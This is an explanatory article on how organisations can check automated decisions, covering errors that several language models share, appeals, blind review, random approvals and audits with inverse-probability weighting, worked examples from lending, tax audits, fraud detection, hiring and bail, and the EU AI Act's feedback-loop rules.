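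Choosing models from different families doesn't reliably help either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for pairs from different families. With another method, the pairs from different families did slightly worse.

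A majority vote can even discard correct answers that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Asking one model repeatedly is a still weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, often gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts at a graduate-level science question, but those answers were wrong 48 per cent of the time.

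Shared errors matter outside the organisation too, because people who are turned down often try elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but 20 rejections from similar models are much weaker evidence of that than they appear.

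### What disagreement can prove

If two judges give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of cases in which they disagree. If they disagree on 20 per cent of cases, the less accurate judge is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. If they agree on everything, each could have any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

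The argument assumes that there is one right answer and that both judges are answering the same question. The first assumption was doubtful for many of the Reddit posts. Guerdan and colleagues note that people often have a broader aim than predicting the model's label. A doctor may judge a patient seriously ill while a model correctly predicts low costs.

A judge can also contradict itself, which shows that at least one of its answers is wrong. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used logical rules, such as that something can't belong to two exclusive categories, to find cases where at least one classifier had to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues extend this to errors that two models share by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both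 models accept both claims, they must share an error.

On three datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. Without using the correct answers, the check could prove that at least 2 to 11 per cent were false. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can find these errors without further assumptions, because the verdicts would be the same if the true and false claims were swapped.

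Collier's test at St George's relied on a contradiction of this kind. If sex and race should not affect a score, then 19 and 37 can't both be correct scores for the same application. The test needed no information about how good a doctor the applicant would have made, but it could find only a bias that somebody had thought to test for.

### Appeals

An appeal is a second opinion requested by the person who lost. Successful appeals are useful for finding specific mistakes, as with the 210 reversed removals of the Colombian cartoon, but they are a poor way to measure how common mistakes are because not everyone who loses appeals.

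Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals, and reviewers correctly reverse 300. The reversal rate is 60 per cent. The platform's error rate was 3 per cent if all the other removals were right, and 98 per cent if all the removals that nobody appealed were wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the 9,500 unappealed removals would narrow this range, but more appeals from the same kind of user might not.

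Using appeals to compare groups is just as risky. If a platform wrongly removes 100 posts in each of two languages, and half the users appeal in the first language but only a tenth in the second, reviewers will reverse 50 removals in the first and 10 in the second. The platform will seem to treat speakers of the first language five times worse. If it uses the appeals to correct its training data, 90 of the 100 wrong labels in the second language will remain, compared with 50 in the first.

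Appeals also miss decisions that were too generous, because someone who wrongly gets a loan or keeps a post online has no reason to appeal. A reviewer who can see the original decision may defer to it, as the annotators deferred to GPT-4, so a failed appeal is weak evidence that the decision was right.

### Keeping a second opinion independent

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent if advisers haven't communicated, or if algorithms use different design principles or sources of information. **Blind review**, in which a reviewer judges the case without seeing the model's answer, prevents direct communication between the two. The organisation also has to hide indirect clues to the model's answer, such as a queue labelled "high risk".

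Blind review need not be slower. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unassisted annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. Part of the difference may be because the assisted annotators also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time.

Blind reviewers can still share errors they learned from the same manual or colleagues. A second panel of assessors at St George's could have reviewed every application blind and marked down the same people. Reviewers with different training are more likely to notice an error like that. Suppose in-house reviewers agree with one another on 90 per cent of cases, and so do outside reviewers, but the two groups agree with each other on only 75 per cent. The two groups are probably applying different standards.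 The outsiders may have found an institutional error, or they may not know about a legitimate local rule, so someone has to examine the reasons for the disagreements.

An organisation that wants reviewers to benefit from the model can have them record their own judgement first, then see the model's answer and make a final decision. Guerdan and colleagues' framework treats the human decision and the model's prediction as separate variables that feed into a joint decision. Ordinary files often keep only the joint decision.

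The log would help explain a rising agreement rate, which is ambiguous on its own. Suppose agreement between the final decisions and the model rises from 85 to 97 per cent over several versions. If agreement before reviewers see the model's answer is still 85 per cent, the reviewers are changing their minds in about 12 per cent of cases, and the organisation can check whether those changes were improvements. If the earlier agreement has also risen to 97 per cent, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned to decide as it does. Comparing them with new reviewers who have never used the model would help distinguish these explanations.

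Reviewers who know they will see the model's answer may put less effort into their first judgement, so asking for it first is probably a weaker safeguard than full blind review. But it produces a label for every case they handle. If the next model were trained on those first judgements instead of the final decisions, the previous model's answer to a case could not directly influence that case's label, though the reviewers' own mistakes would remain.

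## Random decisions and audits as outside evidence

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the model's answer can still repeat their own mistakes. If the case has an observable outcome, an organisation can check both the model and the reviewers by randomly overriding some of their decisions. For example, a lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would have rejected and see who repays.

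### What 300 random approvals show

Suppose a lender's model rejects 10,000 applicants. Before sending the rejections, the lender picks 300 of the applicants at random and gives them loans on its usual terms. If 180 of the 300 repay (60 per cent), the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, 5.5 points, so between 54.5 and 65.5 per cent of all 10,000 would probably have repaid.

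Without those loans, the figure could have been anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The invented lender with the two identical sets of files approved 70 per cent of its applicants, and its records were consistent with an overall repayment rate from 66.5 to 96.5 per cent. If 60 per cent of its rejected applicants would repay, give or take 5.5 points, that range narrows to about 83 to 86 per cent.

Because a lottery chose the 300 rejected applicants who received loans, they differ from the other 9,700 only by chance, even in ways that nobody recorded, such as a court judgment known only to a loan officer. Without the lottery, an analyst would have to make assumptions about how the two groups differ. The margin of error depends on how many people the lender samples and very little on how many it rejects, so 300 loans would be about as informative for a million rejections as for 10,000.

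If the lender earns £100 on a loan that is repaid and loses £600 on a default, it needs 86 per cent of borrowers to repay to break even, so a repayment rate of 60 per cent doesn't justify approving everyone. The same 300 loans can also test new models. If a new model would have approved 100 of them, and 90 of those were repaid, it has probably found good borrowers whom the old model missed.

### Weighting each case by its odds

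A lender may prefer to take most of its chances on applicants who only just failed. This is fine as long as it knows each applicant's odds of selection and corrects for them. The correction, **inverse-probability weighting**, counts each sampled case as one divided by its probability of selection. Someone with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 people, and someone with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100. If pᵢ is the probability of selecting applicant i, yᵢ is 1 for someone who repaid and 0 for someone who didn't, and N is the number of would-be rejects, then

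estimated repayment rate = (1/N) × the sum of yᵢ/pᵢ over the sampled applicants.

On average this counts everybody once, because an applicant has a probability pᵢ of counting 1/pᵢ times.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 rejected applicants were near misses, and the lender approves 200 of them along with 80 of the other 8,000. Of those approved, 150 near misses and 24 others repay. The unweighted repayment rate is 174 out of 280, or 62 per cent. With the weights, the 150 represent 1,500 people and the 24 represent 2,400, so the rate is 3,900 out of 10,000, or 39 per cent. The unweighted rate is far too high because near misses make up most of the sample but only a fifth of the rejections.

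Uneven odds also make the estimate less precise. The margin of error here is about 8 points, compared with 5.7 if the lender had drawn all 280 applicants with equal odds, because the estimate depends so heavily on the 80 applicants who each represent 100.

The recorded odds must also match the actual odds of selection. If staff quietly drop the worst-looking winners of the lottery, the estimate will be wrong. No weight can represent applicants who had no chance of selection. The correction for patrol data has the same limit.

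### How rare errors raise the cost

A sample of 300 is large enough to measure a model's error rate among the people it rejects if that rate is 60 per cent, but too small if it is 1 per cent. The table shows how many cases an organisation needs to measure an error rate to within a fifth of its true value, for example to within 2 percentage points when the true rate is 10 per cent.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 300 cases | Cases needed |
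|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | about 64 |
| 10% | 30 | about 860 |
| 1% | 3 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | about 96,000 |

If all 300 decisions in a random sample turn out to be right, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. But an error that affects one case in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample, even though it would affect 10,000 decisions a year in a system that makes ten million.

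The same arithmetic applies to small groups. If a group makes up 1 per cent of rejections, a random sample of 300 rejections will include about three of its members. The lender can give members of that group a higher chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, but only if it already suspects a problem with that group. Some groups are too small for this to work. If only 40 members apply in a year and the lender approves them all, the margin of error for predicting how next year's applicants will do is still about 15 percentage points.

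### Random tax audits and targeted ones

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has combined random and targeted audits for years. Most of its audits target returns that look likely to under-report tax. It also audits about 15,000 returns a year chosen at random within groups defined by income and claimed credits (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). Examiners check almost every line of these randomly chosen returns.

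The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide and to train a scoring system that helps choose the targeted audits. It keeps the results of the targeted audits out of that system's training data. Its earlier suspicions therefore don't determine the training data for the next version, and the IRS avoids the feedback loop that affects lenders and police forces.

Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both find under-reported tax and estimate its average across the population. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population, so they knew the result of every audit in advance. Each year a simulated agency chose 600 returns out of more than 10,000, learned the results a year late, and estimated the average under-reported tax. They repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets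 of the data.

| How the agency chose returns | Tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amount, with 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, with higher odds for riskier returns | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

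Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied from one run to another.

Targeted audits found more than three times as much money as random ones but gave a biased picture of taxpayers as a whole. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut the bias by more than half, and the drop in revenue was small enough to be due to chance.

The method in the last row sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, picks riskier bins more often, and then picks at random within a bin. Because the agency knows every return's odds of selection, it can use inverse-probability weights, which remove almost all the bias. But individual estimates varied a lot. A rough calculation combining bias and spread puts the typical error at about 25 per cent with this method and 10 per cent with the mostly targeted one. Henderson and colleagues still prefer known odds for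 public agencies, because the mostly targeted method's bias is not guaranteed to stay small. A larger sample would also reduce the spread but might not remove the bias.

Random audits can't reveal evasion that auditors are unable to find. The researchers warn that even these thorough audits may miss evasion by people with very high incomes. If every examiner overlooks the same kind of offshore account, it will be missing from the results of both random and targeted audits.

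### Letting suspicious payments through

When a payment company's model blocks fraud, it also removes examples that the next model needs. If Stripe, an American payments company, blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. According to a description of a Stripe talk at the PyData conference, training only on payments that went through would leave too little fraud in the data, and new models would "forget" how to detect it.

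In another talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Michael Manapat, who worked at Stripe, describes the remedy as adding randomness to the live system, so that engineers can judge the current model correctly and collect unbiased data for the next one. In his example, from slides reposted by Sambuz, the system flags any payment with a risk score above 50, blocks 95 per cent of the flagged payments and lets a random 5 per cent through. Engineers wait about 60 days to learn which of the payments let through were fraudulent.

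Flagged payments are let through with a probability of 0.05, so each one let through represents 20 flagged payments (1/0.05). If 4,000 of those let through turn out to be fraudulent, the model must have flagged about 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds scored too low to be flagged, the model caught 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89 per cent. Without the weights, an engineer would count 4,000 out of 14,000 and conclude that the model caught only 29 per cent of frauds. The method doesn't depend on the slides' figures, which may be illustrative.

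In this example, it also lets through 4,000 frauds that the company could have stopped, and its customers have to deal with them.

### An exploration bonus in hiring

An organisation learns little from many of the cases it selects at random. It can instead choose the people for whom the model's predictions are least certain. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as data science and consulting at a Fortune 500 company, where recruiters reject 95 per cent of applicants on the basis of their CVs.

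The researchers compared the recruiters with two models, both trained to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The ordinary model picks the applicants with the best predictions. The exploring model gives each applicant a score of

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is larger for people who are unlike those in the training data. Between two applicants with the same prediction, it picks the less familiar one. The bonus shrinks as the model collects data on people like them.

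| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models selected people the company was much more likely to hire. The ordinary model halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model had a slightly lower hiring rate, possibly because it selected some unfamiliar candidates to learn about them.

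The company never used either model. Li and colleagues ran them on old applications, and could add an applicant's result to the training data only if the recruiters had also interviewed that person. To estimate the hiring rates, the researchers weighted the interviewed applicants by the inverse of their chance of getting an interview. Nobody had set those chances in advance, so the researchers had to estimate them from the recruiters' past choices. This works only if the data included all the important information the recruiters had. That is plausible, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly standardised forms, but a real lottery would not require this assumption.

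The outcome is also the company's own hiring decision. If its managers undervalue some candidates at interview, a model that explores will learn to predict that prejudice more accurately. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results show whether models improve hiring by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for only a small number of employees.

Uncertainty also doesn't always mean there is something to learn. In the tax simulation, a similar bonus for uncertainty led the agency to audit more people with high incomes, but the agency did not find more unpaid tax. Henderson and colleagues think this happened because predictions for those people are less reliable. Such a bonus will keep favouring these cases even if more data wouldn't improve the predictions much.

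### Strict and lenient officials

Sometimes an organisation has already randomised its decisions without meaning to. Courts often assign cases by rota, so different judges see similar defendants. If one judge is stricter than another, the difference in their defendants' outcomes shows what happens to the people the two judges would treat differently.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge jails 100 before trial and releases 900, of whom 180 miss their court date. The strict judge jails 200 and releases 800, of whom 120 miss it. The strict judge jails 100 more people and prevents 60 missed appearances, so about 60 of those 100 additional defendants would have missed court if released.

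Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of variation to test models. An analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are known, and uses the model to pick the 100 riskiest to jail. If 75 of those 100 missed court, jailing them would leave 105 missed appearances, compared with the strict judge's 120, with the same number of people jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made this comparison with New York judges in the bail study that found a model of past decisions could outperform the judges it imitated.

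The comparison rests on several assumptions:

- **Chance assignment.** The judges must see similar defendants. A rota may ensure this within one courthouse and shift, but not if one judge handles all the violent cases.
- **No other influence.** Judges must affect the outcome only through the decision to jail or release. If the lenient judge's court also sends text reminders, its released defendants will miss fewer dates for that reason.
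- **The same order.** The subtraction that gave 60 out of 100 also requires the strict judge to jail everyone the lenient judge would jail. If they disagree about who is risky, and not only about how much risk to accept, the difference mixes two groups of people. The test of the model doesn't need this assumption, because it only compares totals.

Li and colleagues could check some of this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Among recruiters who had handled more than 50 applications, one at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than one at the 25th. Leniency was unrelated to applicants' recorded characteristics, as it should be under random assignment, and strict and lenient recruiters seemed to rank applicants in a similar order. If recruiters had been good at spotting quality that the data omitted, the applicants passed by strict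 recruiters should have done better at interview, but they did not.

An organisation can gather this kind of evidence without deliberately releasing or approving anyone, but it needs many more cases. With 1,000 defendants per judge, the estimate of 60 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 31 points. Releasing 100 such defendants at random would reduce the margin to about 10 points. The evidence also provides no information about people whom even the most lenient official turned down, such as the 100 defendants jailed by the most lenient judge.

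### Who pays for the evidence

Chien and colleagues found in simulations that random approvals can bring an excluded group back into a lender's data, but they also explain how these approvals can hurt applicants. An applicant may take a loan offer as a sign that the lender thinks they can repay it. If they default, their credit score falls and they may find it harder to borrow again. Favouring the lowest-scoring applicants collects more information about them but also exposes them to more of this harm.

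The harm from random decisions varies greatly with what is being decided. St George's could have interviewed some randomly chosen rejected applicants without burdening anyone much except the interviewers. A randomly released defendant might hurt somebody who never agreed to take part. The burden of random tax audits mostly falls on people who have done nothing wrong, and more than half of the random audits in the simulation found less than $200. The IRS has been doing fewer random audits in recent years and is under pressure to cut them further.

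Lenders can limit their losses by making the random loans small. Using the earlier figures of £100 earned on a repaid loan and £600 lost on a default, the 300 approvals would cost the lender £54,000. Loans a tenth of the size would cost about a tenth as much, though people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones.

The legal limits on random decisions also depend on what is being decided. Chien and colleagues suggest that a lottery might seem fair in lending but could violate the US constitutional right to equal treatment if courts used one when predicting reoffending. Lenders that must explain refusals would find it hard to justify approving only one of two people with identical records. But some public bodies must produce sound estimates. In 2018 the US government's budget office told federal agencies to use statistically valid estimates of improper payments, with a margin of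 error of 3 percentage points or less, though later guidance gave them more discretion.

Results can also arrive too late to help. In Stripe's example the wait is about two months, and most tax audits take about a year. If a loan counts as good only after two years of repayments, a lender that retrains monthly will release 24 versions of its model before the first random approvals produce a complete result. St George's would have had to admit some rejected applicants and wait years to see how they did as doctors. A lottery therefore works best when it runs permanently and produces new results every month, rather than being run once after something goes wrong.

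### When there is no outcome to wait for

Leaving a flagged post online doesn't show whether removing it would have been right. Checking moderation decisions therefore means giving a random sample to people who are better placed to judge them, for example because they speak the language, know the local politics and have more time. These reviewers should judge the posts without seeing the original decisions.

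Even so, random selection fixes the main weakness of appeals. In the earlier example, the error rate among 10,000 removals could have been anywhere from 3 to 98 per cent, because nobody had checked the 9,500 that users didn't appeal. Suppose a panel reviews 300 of those, chosen at random, and finds that 30 were wrong. That implies about 950 wrong removals among the 9,500. Adding the 300 that reviewers reversed on appeal gives an overall error rate of about 12.5 per cent, with a range of roughly 9 to 16.

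The platform should also sample posts it left up, because appeals miss them. Violations are rare among these posts, so it makes sense to sample suspicious ones at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for this.

The panel's own mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of removals are wrong and the panel judges 95 per cent of posts correctly. It will catch 95 per cent of the wrong removals (1.9 per cent of all removals), but it will also wrongly object to 5 per cent of the correct ones (4.9 per cent of all removals). The platform would see an error rate of 6.8 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the apparent errors would be the panel's. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the panel misreads a rule in the same way as the moderators, it will miss the resulting errors, and the platform will underestimate how common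 they are.

### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning once they are on sale or in use (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with "appropriate" measures. The article doesn't specify those measures, so it doesn't require random approvals or any other source of outside evidence.

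The wording clearly covers a system that updates itself in use. It is less clear whether the wording covers a bank that trains a new model on last year's decisions and releases it as a separate product, which is how many of the loops described here work. A model that nobody updates can also distort the records people later rely on. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, think such loops may still matter under Article 15(1), the general requirement for accuracy and robustness.

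None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rule without changing it. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, hiring and admission to education, but not content moderation. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

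Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Whether the rule covers an older system trained on its own decisions could therefore depend on whether retraining on new records counts as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The amendment also adds Article 4a, which lets a wider range of organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. A lender could use such data to find out whether its random approvals include enough people from a minority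 to show how that group repays. The article does not oblige these organisations to check for bias.
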